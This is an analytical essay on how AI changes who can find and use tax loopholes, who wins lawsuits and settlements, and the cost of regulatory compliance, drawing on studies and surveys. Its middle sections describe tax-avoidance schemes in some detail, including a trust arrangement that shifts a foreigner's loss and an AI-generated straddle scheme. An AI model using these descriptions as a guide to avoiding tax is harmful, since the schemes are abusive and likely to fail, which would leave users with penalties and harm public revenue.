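Unlike someone who appeals or complains, a taxpayer who uses a loophole usually doesn't ask an official to decide in his favour. He arranges his affairs so that the wording of the law gives him a smaller tax bill, files his return and keeps the money unless the tax authority notices and objects. Designing these arrangements has been expensive, because the American lawyers who specialise in them often charge more than $1,000 an hour. If AI can do part of that work, more people can afford to use loopholes, but the tax authority can also look for loopholes before anyone uses them.

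### How a strategy is built

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructs 36 known US tax-minimization strategies in a dataset called Shelter Check. Most come from a list of abusive schemes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes. The list doesn't give enough detail for anyone to copy a scheme, so each reconstruction took a tax lawyer at least nine hours.

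Every strategy starts from authorities (the statutes, regulations, rulings and court decisions it relies on) and background facts about the people involved. The steps are the transactions those people carry out. The legal analysis then explains, point by point, why the steps lower the tax bill under those authorities.

Strategy 1 aims to move a tax loss from a foreigner who owes no American tax to an American taxpayer, T. The foreigner owns an asset now worth $20, with a basis (the amount that tax law counts as its cost) of $100. Selling it would produce an $80 loss, which the foreigner can't use. The strategy would give T that loss while the foreigner keeps rights worth $20.

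In the first of five steps, the foreigner puts the asset into a trust. According to the analysis, section 1015(b) of the tax code lets the trust take over the $100 basis. In the fourth step, T receives the sole power to take a second trust's property or income for himself. American law generally treats a person with that power as the owner of the trust's property, so when that trust sells the asset for $20, the $80 loss goes on T's return. If T pays tax at 37%, he saves $29.60 from a loss he never suffered.

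Giving the power to the foreigner instead of T would leave T with no loss to claim. The dataset includes one such sabotaged step for each strategy, to test whether a model notices that the strategy no longer works.

### Arguable positions and correct ones

Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a "viable" position, which has a reasonable basis in the law, from a correct one, which a court would uphold. In the United States, a taxpayer who discloses a viable position on her return may escape penalties even if a court later rejects it. She then owes little more than the tax she was avoiding and the interest on it.

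Suppose a scheme saves $100,000, costs $20,000 to set up and has an 80% chance of failing in court. If failure brings a 20% penalty and the chance of an audit is 5%, the taxpayer would pay back $4,800 on average (5% × 80% × $120,000) and end up about $75,000 ahead. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, the scheme remains profitable on average until the chance of an audit exceeds 83%. To deter such schemes, the IRS therefore has to find the returns that use them as well as win in court.

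Some tax strategies that look abusive are legal. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) describes business owners who used their Roth IRAs, retirement accounts whose growth is tax-free, to own companies that collected commissions on the businesses' exports. The businesses deducted the commissions, and the companies paid no tax on them. The IRS objected, but an appeals court allowed the savings because Congress had enacted the rules for both the accounts and the companies. This means that only Congress can close a loophole of this kind.

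### What language models made of the 36 strategies

The researchers first asked four models whether each strategy met its goals, without showing them the experts' analysis. They then asked again with the sabotaged step in place. The table shows how many of the 36 strategies each model approved.

| Model | Working strategies called viable | Working strategies called correct | Broken strategies called viable | Broken strategies called correct |
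|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers rewrote the sabotaged steps until the first three models stopped calling any of them correct. They did this because the models kept inventing facts that would rescue the broken strategies. They made no such adjustment for viability, and the models approved as viable between a third and five-sixths of strategies that no expert would accept.

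The models were also mediocre at filling in a missing step, and the best of them matched the original on slightly over half of 144 steps. In the hardest test, two older models had to design the whole strategy from only the authorities, background facts and goals. An expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models' grades for a sample of these strategies agreed poorly with the expert's, so a person still had to check each one.

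One of o1-preview's 11 successes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools money from several investors, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. For example, if a taxpayer holds 90% of the fund and each side of the straddle moves by $1,000, the fund sells the losing side first and passes $900 of the loss to him. The other investors then pay in enough to reduce his share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and only $100 of the gain goes to him. He reports a net loss of $800, although the straddle as a whole broke even. The other investors report a net gain of $800, so the scheme saves tax only if their tax rate is lower than his. Selling both sides in one year avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles.

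*ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) reports that a search of court decisions and IRS documents found nothing like the model's strategy. But it also says that the strategy would probably lose in court, and that a taxpayer who used it would probably have to report it to the IRS. The expert's top grade meant that the strategy worked under the legal authorities in the prompt, but a court can also apply doctrines such as substance over form, which lets it tax what a transaction really does. The strategy was therefore arguable, which may be enough for a client who doesn't expect an audit.

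These models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same tests with the much stronger models of late 2026. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the researchers have released only five of the 36 strategies, partly to keep the rest out of future training data and partly to avoid helping people minimise their taxes. They have shared the full set with IRS researchers.

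### Searching rules by machine

The best 2026 evidence on finding loopholes comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues), which covers many kinds of rules. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems and trained a model on them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score best. Of the 72 systems, 32 used a real regulation as it was worded before the authorities closed a known loophole. The model saw the rules and how its plan would be scored, but was not told to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers patched the rules and continued training.

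The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. The untrained model found 54% when sampled the same number of times, so most of the ability was there before training, perhaps because the model had read about some of these loopholes. Closing one loophole led the model to subtler ones.

Another approach is to translate the law into code and let a program explore it. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) did this for a selection of corporate and tax rules from several countries. The program generated many ways for an American company with one patent to set up foreign subsidiaries. The researchers compared only structures that earned the same revenue in the same countries, so under neutral tax rules all of them should have kept similar profits.

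Some structures kept far more than others, and the most profitable group relied heavily on two Dutch provisions. An analysis of who licensed the patent to whom recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions in tax. An Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it on to the companies that sell the product. The researchers knew about the scheme beforehand and chose laws relevant to it, so the result shows that the method can work but not that it can find anything new.

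Fratrič and colleagues found that language models were too unreliable at translating law into code, and saw this as the main obstacle to making tax planning widely available. The obstacle has become smaller. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima et al., October 2026) reported that GPT-6 had turned American tax forms and their instructions into a program that reproduced every test return correctly. Forms are easier to translate than statutes, because officials have already turned the law into definite instructions. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) favours writing tax laws partly as code, but notes that legislators leave some terms, such as "gift", ambiguous on purpose.

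Businesses are already selling this kind of analysis. The legal scholar Scott Shapiro has a company that translates the rules on certain tax-favoured employee benefit plans into formal logic and checks them with theorem-proving software, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*. Parties could use similar tools to search large numbers of contracts and statutes for weaknesses.

In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) worry about legal flaws that could disrupt a government. In computer security, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Their legal version is a new discovery, made outside the legal system, about what existing law means. It takes effect without a court case, causes serious disruption and takes weeks or months to repair. In 2017, Australia's Deputy Prime Minister had to resign because he held a second citizenship, which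 the constitution had forbidden for members of parliament since 1901. The crisis over dual citizens lasted about 18 months.

For each test of the models, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers hide one damaging change in a real statute. The best model, a 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10% of the flaws, with a margin of error of 13.5 points, so its true rate may have been close to zero. Exploiting such a flaw requires a reason to cause disruption, but no wealth or taxable income. If models become good at finding these flaws, a small campaign group or a hostile state could exploit one as easily as a large company.

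### Who can use a find

A strategy is worth buying if it saves more in tax than it costs to plan. The table shows how much money a taxpayer must shelter to break even.

| Cost of planning | Scheme saves 20% of the sheltered amount | Scheme saves 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

If AI cuts the cost from $200,000 to $20,000, a dentist with her own practice or a family selling a small company could afford the scheme. A nurse on a $60,000 salary would gain nothing at that price. At $2,000 she could break even on paper, but her employer reports her wages to the IRS and withholds the tax, so she has little income to rearrange. People on low incomes also pay lower rates, so they save less on each dollar they shelter. Cheaper planning therefore spreads loopholes from the very rich to the affluent well before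 it helps most wage earners.

AI also doesn't supply the people and circumstances a strategy requires. In strategy 1, T needs a foreigner who owns an asset that has lost most of its value, as well as trustees and a lawyer to set up the trusts. A wealthy family's advisers may already know such people, while a chatbot user has to find them.

Ready-made strategies reach more clients. Thomson Reuters' *Ready to Advise strategies* lists tax-saving ideas that subscribing accountants can offer. One new entry covers gifts to family members that reduce gift and estate taxes. Few families need it, because the 2017 tax law left fewer than one estate in 1,000 owing estate tax, according to Bruce Schneier's *Hacking the Tax Code*. Local experience still matters. The Jerusalem Post's *Can AI tax agents replace human experience in the tax field?* points out that Israeli officials hold unpublished positions,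 which accountants learn on the job or in audit meetings. Galanter's repeat players accumulate this kind of knowledge.

### Who finds loopholes first, and who keeps them

Schneier, a computer security expert, compares the tax code to software, with loopholes as its vulnerabilities and thousands of tax lawyers and accountants examining every line for them. In *New Book*, the post announcing his *A Hacker's Mind*, he extends the comparison to any system of rules. He argues that the powerful find more loopholes because they can pay for the search, and keep more of them because they have the influence to get them tolerated or, through lobbying, written into law. AI mostly weakens the first part of this argument, because it makes the search cheaper but doesn't give anyone more influence over which loopholes survive.

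But the rich don't keep every loophole. In September 2026, *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026) reported signs that the authorities were preparing to act against a strategy that the investment firm AQR had popularised among wealthy people. By then, users of the strategy had already had time to benefit.

The opposing argument is that the government can search for loopholes first. Blair-Stanek and colleagues (2022) propose running every draft law, regulation and tax ruling through software that looks for new tax avoidance strategies. Suppose there are 100,000 existing laws, regulations and rulings, and each loophole combines two of them. The government would need 100,000 comparisons to check one new draft against the rest, whereas an adviser searching all the existing law afterwards would need about five billion.

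One loophole came from a 1974 IRS ruling that gave certain shares a basis of zero. This looked bad for taxpayers, because a low basis usually means a larger taxable gain on a sale. But another rule used basis to measure the tax on money that American companies brought home from foreign subsidiaries. The accounting firm PwC designed a share swap that gave the relevant property a basis of zero, so its clients could bring cash home without paying the tax. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. Checking the ruling against other tax rules in 1974 might have revealed the loophole, and one added sentence would have closed it.

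False alarms make it hard to check a draft law for loopholes with AI. Suppose software proposes 1,000 combinations for a draft law, of which 10 are real loopholes. If it filters them as accurately as o3 did in the Shelter Check test, it passes on all or nearly all of the real ones and about 330 that don't work. At three hours each, an expert needs about 1,000 hours to sort them, and Congress often doesn't wait that long. An adviser faces the same false alarms but can stop at the first strategy that works, while the drafters need to find them all. Better models would help both sides, but they would help the drafters more if they reduced false alarms enough to make a complete check feasible.

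Blair-Stanek and colleagues also wanted taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools unavailable to the public. They feared that a large accounting or law firm would build a private search tool and quietly use it for its best-paying clients. But they found their one new strategy with o1-preview, which was publicly available, so the rule would not have covered it. As public models improve, the rule would miss more of the strategies it was meant to catch. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, also expects machines to find loopholes before lawyers do.

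### Audits and mass-market schemes

Searching draft laws does not help with tax returns that people have already filed. The IRS needs auditors to check those, and it has been losing them. According to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which draws on an inspector general's report, audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. The IRS started about 43,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025, down from 58,000 a year earlier. New audits of partnerships, which are often used for complex tax planning, fell from 6,709 in 2023 to 1,589 in 2025. Audit revenue fell by 35% in a year.

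In 2025, the IRS proposed $7.7 billion in extra tax from mail audits, which need fewer staff, up from $6 billion. The amount from in-person audits had fallen from $24.1 billion to $19.1 billion since 2023. The IRS also uses software to compare returns with what employers and banks report. This works well for wages and interest, but it can't detect that T in strategy 1 never suffered the loss he claimed. An agency that replaces auditors with this kind of matching will check ordinary incomes more thoroughly than complicated ones.

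AI could do better at catching tax shelters if it looked for suspicious patterns across returns. Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS until 2025, argues in Bloomberg Government's *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026) that the agency's growing use of AI should worry people who buy shelters now. The IRS usually has three years to audit a return, and longer in cases of fraud, so it can check today's returns with the software it has in 2028 or 2029. This method is slower than searching the law, because a pattern appears only after enough people have used a strategy. It may never detect a scheme designed for five rich clients.

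Schemes for the mass market are easier to detect, and their buyers often lose the most. Werfel describes one that promised a $250,000 charitable deduction for a $50,000 investment. At a 37% tax rate, the deduction appears to save $92,500 in tax, for a profit of $42,500. If the IRS rejects the deduction, the buyer loses the $50,000 and must repay the $92,500 with interest and possibly penalties, while the promoter keeps the fee. Many buyers believed the scheme was legal because it came with opinion letters and professional documents, which AI now makes cheap to produce.

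China has gone in the opposite direction from the United States on tax audits. TaxProf Blog's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Tax Law* (2026) reports that Chinese audits have intensified and spread to new sectors over the past two years. It predicts that audits of American multinationals there will increase markedly further, largely because of Golden Tax IV, a national tax data system.

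### AI help with an ordinary return

Most people want a correct tax return and have no use for a trust or a straddle. Han and colleagues tested whether current models produce correct returns, using cases with answers prepared by accountants. They counted a return as correct only if it met a strict standard. The table shows the share of 2025 returns each model got right.

| Model | Working alone | With web search | After writing and debugging a tax program |
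|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

The last column seems to be based on slightly fewer returns than the others, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Without a program, the models got between 83% and 89% of individual lines right, but one wrong line can make a whole return wrong. Web search may have helped because Congress had changed some rules for 2025, including the cap on deductions for state and local taxes.

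The test includes complicated cases, and someone with one job and no investments should do better than these figures. Even so, it is safer to ask a chatbot what to claim and let ordinary tax software do the sums. Farris (2026), in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, writes that accountants now spend time correcting AI-generated mistakes before they lead to audits. Accountants have an interest in saying this, but the test results make it believable.

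The largest gains for people on low incomes probably come from credits they already qualify for. The IRS has long estimated that about a fifth of eligible workers don't claim the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. A worker who claims a $2,500 credit gains as much as someone who shelters $12,500 in a scheme that saves 20%, without relying on a strategy that might fail in court. A chatbot can ask about her children and earnings and tell her she may qualify. But she has to ask it about her taxes first, and she has to file a return to get the credit.

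## Unequal access to legal AI tools and data

A worker can ask a chatbot about a tax credit, but every company she deals with can use the same chatbot. Companies can also use software built for their own disputes, and records of how thousands of earlier ones ended. In *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, Engstrom and Engstrom (2023) predict that legal technology will favour the "haves", at least in the near to medium term, because the strongest tools need confidential settlement data and technical staff, and mostly large organisations that litigate often have both. Their chapter came out about two months after ChatGPT and discusses older kinds of software, so general-purpose models may have made parts of the argument out of date.

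### How an insurer prices an injury

One example is Colossus, a program that most large American car insurers have used to value injury claims. Before Colossus, an insurer's employee would add up the injured person's medical bills and multiply the total by two or three. With Colossus, the employee enters details of the injury, the treatment and the lost wages, along with the name of the claimant's lawyer. The program scores the injury's severity and converts the score into a range of settlement offers, using data on the insurer's past practice. At some insurers, staff need a supervisor's approval to offer a sum outside the range.

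The consulting firm McKinsey, which helped the insurer Allstate introduce its Colossus program, reported that payments fell by around 20% on the claims Colossus evaluated. Part of the fall may have come from catching exaggerated claims, but critics allege that some insurers left large settlements out of the program's data or set it to take 10–20% off every claim. Claimants can't check this because nobody publishes what insurers usually pay. About half of injury claims by people with lawyers end before anyone files a lawsuit.

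Walmart worked with a law firm and a technology company to build a similar system for employment disputes and falls in shops. It drafts court papers and predicts how a case would end and what it would cost to fight, based partly on who the plaintiff's lawyer is. Better forecasts help Walmart "play for rules", in Galanter's phrase, by settling strong claims and fighting weak ones.

Companies distort the public record when they settle strong claims privately and take weak ones to trial, a practice Engstrom and Engstrom call the "litigation of losers". Suppose ten people have similar injuries. Five have good evidence and would win $60,000 each in court, and the other five would win $20,000 each. If all ten went to trial, the average award would be $40,000. If the company settles the five strong claims privately, the public record contains only awards of $20,000. In many states, judges compare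 an award with earlier ones for similar injuries to decide whether it is reasonable, so the next person with a strong claim starts from a figure that is too low. A chatbot with access to every published decision would give her the same low figure.

Their view of document review software is more mixed. A lawyer labels a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software sorts the rest. If this cuts the cost of checking a document from $1 to 20 cents, a judge could let the plaintiff ask for five times as many documents at the same total cost. The judge could also leave the request unchanged, and the defendant would keep the saving. So who benefits depends on the judge's ruling as well as on who owns the software.

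### What general-purpose models change

The argument about technical staff has held up least well. The company behind Walmart's system reported that a law firm had used its tools on 5,000 employment disputes and cut the cost of preparing pleadings and requests for documents to between an eighth and a sixth of what it had been. Anyone can now have a chatbot draft such papers. Lawyers mostly use the same products as the public. In a survey by the State Bar of Texas (2026), 63% of the lawyers who used AI used ChatGPT, and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular specialist product.

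The argument about data has held up better, since no chatbot has an insurer's settlement records. A driver claiming for a back injury needs such records because almost any sum is arguable, but a passenger claiming for a late flight doesn't, because European law fixes the compensation. Many companies don't seem to use forecasts based on such records yet, though. According to Bloomberg Law's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*, 28% of organisations used predictive analytics to prevent lawsuits, fewer than used any other AI tool for that purpose.

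Specialist products also cost much more. Poggio (2024), in *AI Legal Tools Could Be Too Pricey For Those Most In Need*, gives prices from May 2024:

| Product | Price per month |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Thomson Reuters | $250 |
| Gavel, which automates legal forms | $83 to $459 |
| Claude's "pro" plan | $20 |
| ChatGPT's basic plan | free, with an older model |

A tenant who needed help for two months would have paid $40 for Claude or $500 for CoCounsel. A lawyer could spread CoCounsel's $3,000 annual price over a hundred clients, or $30 each. Even $20 a month is a lot for some people, and a New York bar official told Poggio that many struggle to get online at all.

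It isn't clear that the more expensive specialist tools produce better work. In the law-student trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, the specialist product's main advantage over a general model was fewer hallucinations. General chatbots have since gained web search, which probably narrows that gap, although they still can't search a publisher's private database. A lawyer checking whether a court has set aside a decision needs such a database more than a tenant trying to get her deposit back does.

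### Bargaining through unequal agents

People who rely on a free or small model may still do worse against a stronger one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products, such as phones, cars and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Compared with a deal between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1–2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and got 7–14% less when selling to it.

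The seller's model therefore mattered more than the buyer's. Consumers are usually buyers, so on these figures a shopper gains little from a better agent, while a shop has good reason to pay for one. Weak buyer agents also made mistakes, and some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

Blunders seem to disappear quickly as models improve, so a person may not need the most expensive model to avoid a terrible deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, found that under one set of rules the weakest group of models agreed to loss-making contracts in 22.4% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best models.

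A person could get a somewhat worse AI model without knowing it. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) had 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with $100 each to spend. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker model lost roughly an eighth of the price. One broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, to the same buyer.

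The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Anthropic sells both models and benefits from showing that the better one is worth paying for, but the random assignment makes the price difference credible. A legal claim leaves less room for haggling than a used bike, because both sides can point to a contract or a statute. If the same one-eighth difference applied to a $5,000 settlement, it would be $625, and the claimant would have no second market to compare it with.

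Giving everyone the same model would not make bargaining equal. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and who had written the instructions often mattered more than shared information or code. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had almost no effect. Claude had interviewed the users and written the instructions from their answers, which may have evened out differences in how well people explain what they want.

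### Who has adopted AI

Most surveys of lawyers' AI use come from companies that sell to lawyers, and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer them. Blake's *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (2026) covers a survey by Best Lawyers, which ranks law firms. LawSites (2026) covers a survey by 8am, which sells software to small firms, and LawSites (2025) covers a survey of legal aid organisations. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) is based on a survey of company lawyers, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a survey of lawyers in general.

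| Who was asked | Sponsor and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US law firms with 20 or more lawyers, 2026 | Best Lawyers | 28% have fully introduced AI in several practice areas, up from 11% |
| US law firms with 150 or more lawyers, 2026 | Best Lawyers | 56% have done so, up from 23% |
| Legal professionals, mostly in firms of one to five lawyers, autumn 2025 | 8am, over 1,300 people | 69% use AI for work |
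| Texas lawyers, 2026 | State Bar of Texas | 62% use AI, up from 30% in 2024 |
| Lawyers, 2026 | Bloomberg Law, over 700 people | 83% use AI |
| US company legal departments, 2026 | Everlaw, which sells litigation software, 300 people | 86% use AI, up from 52% in a similar 2025 survey |
| US legal aid, May 2025 | Everlaw with a legal aid association and others, 112 people | 74% of organisations use AI |

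Individual lawyers in small firms seem to use AI about as much as the profession as a whole. However, Best Lawyers found that 95% of firms with 150 or more lawyers had clear policies on using AI in client matters, compared with 26% of lawyers working alone. In the 8am survey, 54% of respondents said their firm offered no training in using AI responsibly and planned none. Small firms therefore have the same drafting tools as large ones but fewer safeguards against citing invented cases.

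The legal aid figure is encouraging, compared with only 37% for the wider profession. In 2024, Colleen Chien, who had run the trial of AI tools with legal aid workers, told Poggio that legal aid offices might not get the most advanced technology. The survey shows that they adopted AI early, but it counts any use, so an office with a few free accounts counts the same as one with a system connected to its case files.

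### Whether the savings reach clients

Companies have begun to pay less for some legal work. In Everlaw's 2026 survey, 13% of company lawyers reported significant savings from their outside firms' use of AI, 56% moderate savings and 23% slight ones (Pasternak 2026, *New Research*). In the same survey, 54% said they were already sending less work to outside firms. A year earlier, only 7% of respondents to another survey had noticed a fall in the total cost of a matter (Best Law Firms, *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real*). The two surveys' results on savings aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covered 657 people in 30 countries and asked about total cost.

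Companies' ability to do this work themselves gives them bargaining power that individuals lack, though they don't win every argument about price. LawSites reported in January 2026 that companies want bills to reflect the time AI saves, while law firms complain that purchasing departments convert every new pricing idea back into hourly rates. Company legal departments still face rising outside fees, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Costs Outpace Budget Gains For In-House Legal Teams*.

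People and small businesses mostly hire smaller firms, whose prices have barely changed. Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, describes billing records from more than 60,000 small and midsized firms, which are better evidence than a survey. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, hourly rates stayed the same in three of the four firm-size groups and rose 4.3% in the fourth. Monthly billings grew by 5–8%, which 8am attributes to firms invoicing more of their recorded time. The records don't show whether each case now takes fewer hours. In the 8am survey, only 6% of respondents said clients were asking for price cuts because of AI.

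Fixed fees would at least tell a client the price in advance, but they fell from 16% to 15% of invoices over the same period. They are common for routine work, at 87.7% of invoices from traffic firms and 64% from immigration firms, but rare in civil litigation (6.7%) and family law (2.8%). Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026) reports that fixed fees cover 53% of matters in Britain and Ireland. That figure is not directly comparable with the 15% because it counts matters rather than invoices, and a long hourly case can produce a dozen invoices while a fixed-fee case may produce one.

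Clients who pay a fixed fee don't automatically benefit when AI saves their lawyer time. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and AI cuts a ten-hour job to six. A client who pays by the hour saves $1,200, but one who pays a fixed fee of $3,000 saves nothing until another lawyer offers to do the job for less.

Cheaper work could also lead lawyers to take cases they used to turn down. Engstrom and Engstrom cite a median jury award of $17,000 in car accident cases in 2005, which would earn a lawyer working for a share of the award about $5,500. If a trial takes 60 hours and each hour costs the firm $150, the case costs $9,000 and loses money even if the lawyer wins. If 25 of those hours are in court and AI halves the other 35, the cost falls to about $6,400, which is still more than the fee. AI would therefore help most with small cases that settle early or have short hearings. Neither the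 billing records nor the surveys show whether lawyers have started taking more of these cases.

### What a tool can't supply

A person with an excellent chatbot still needs evidence. Colossus, software that insurers use to value injury claims, scores an injury partly by its documented treatment, so someone who couldn't afford physiotherapy may get a lower score than someone with the same injury and better health insurance. A person suing also needs standing, meaning she must have suffered the harm herself, so a tenant can't sue over her neighbour's eviction.

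Many people also can't afford to wait for a trial. Suppose an insurer offers an injured driver $8,000 now, and a trial in two years would bring her $12,000 on average. If she is behind on rent and borrowing at 40% a year, the $12,000 is worth only about $6,100 to her today, so she should take the offer. If she had savings earning 5% instead, it would be worth about $10,900, and she should refuse. AI can do this calculation for her, but it can't lend her the money she needs to wait for the trial.

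Insurers also consider who would argue the case. Some American firms that handle injury claims in bulk never go to trial, and Engstrom and Engstrom cite this as one reason claimants' lawyers did not resist Colossus. McKinsey advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law". A claimant whose only help is a chatbot poses even less threat of a trial, unless she is willing to argue the case herself.

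Finally, a conversation with a chatbot may not stay private. American law generally protects confidential conversations between client and lawyer, and much of what each side prepares for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that neither protection covered documents that a fraud defendant had created with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, its terms did not promise confidentiality, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. That month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about using ChatGPT for the case, because it considered the material preparation for the lawsuit. Neither ruling binds other courts.

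Under either ruling, a company whose lawyers run its AI tools is better placed than a person who describes her problem to a chatbot before she has a lawyer. Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer.

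## The cost of complying with rules for large and small firms

Businesses also have to follow rules when nobody is suing them. A bank reports suspicious payments, and an online shop tells customers what it does with their data. Much of the cost of this work, known as compliance, is fixed, meaning it depends little on the firm's size. Reading a new privacy law takes as long for a shop with 500 customers as for one with five million.

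### One duty, spread over more or fewer people

If complying with a rule costs every firm $100,000 a year, it costs $10,000 per employee in a firm of 10 and $100 per employee in a firm of 1,000. That total is realistic in some industries. According to InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*, 61% of American investment advisers spend between $100,001 and $999,999 a year on compliance. The table shows how AI could change the cost per employee.

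| | Firm of 10 | Firm of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $100 | $9,900 |
| AI cuts the whole duty by 80% | $2,000 | $20 | $1,980 |
| AI cuts only the paperwork by 80%, and paperwork is 60% of the duty | $5,200 | $52 | $5,148 |
| AI cuts the whole duty by 80%, but only the large firm uses it | $10,000 | $20 | $9,980 |

If both firms use AI, the small one still pays a hundred times as much per worker to comply, but the gap in dollars shrinks. The dollar gap matters more to the small firm than the ratio, because the firm has to cover it through higher prices or lower wages.

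AI can take over more of the work of complying with some rules than with others. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, train staff and file reports. They don't expect it to do physical work or replace steps that need human input. It can't shorten a waiting period, so a rule that makes a firm hold back a product for six months costs as much as before. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom they cite, expects compliance costs to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think more will remain.

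### What firms of different sizes spend

The broadest American measurement of compliance costs shows that the burden does not fall steadily as firms grow, as it would if all the costs were fixed. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) classed 829 of the 19,636 occupational tasks in a government database as regulation-related. They estimated how much of each occupation's time these tasks take, which was 34.3% for compliance officers, and applied the shares to wage records for about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

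For example, a firm might have one compliance officer on $80,000 and nine other workers on $50,000 each who do no compliance work. If $27,440 of the officer's pay goes to compliance tasks, the firm spends about 5.2% of its $530,000 wage bill on compliance. The average firm spent 1.34%, or 3.33% on a broader definition that includes tax compliance.

The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. In the version of the paper later published under the same title, Trebbi and Zhang report that this share is 47% larger for firms of about 500 than for the smallest firms, and 18% larger than for the largest. The share is therefore about a quarter larger for the largest firms than for the smallest.

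Trebbi and colleagues find two causes for this pattern. Many rules exempt small firms or apply to them more lightly, so the burden grows as a firm passes each threshold. Beyond 500 employees, fixed costs matter more. Larger firms give more of the work to specialists, whose share of it almost triples between firms of 50 employees and firms of 5,000. Trebbi and colleagues find no evidence that the pattern arises because inspectors go easier on small firms.

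Compliance costs seem to follow a different pattern in banking. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses ten years of surveys in which American community banks estimated the share of each type of expense that went on compliance. The table gives the lowest and highest annual averages from 2015 to 2024.

| Type of expense | Smallest quarter of banks | Largest quarter of banks |
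|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

The smallest banks attributed a larger share of every type of cost to compliance in every year, although the difference in legal costs was statistically clear only in 2017. Williams (2025) quotes a summary by a colleague and Siems, chief economist of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which runs the survey: "The smaller the bank, the bigger the bite." The shares are bankers' own estimates, and bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to guess high. A large share of a small consulting bill may also be little money.

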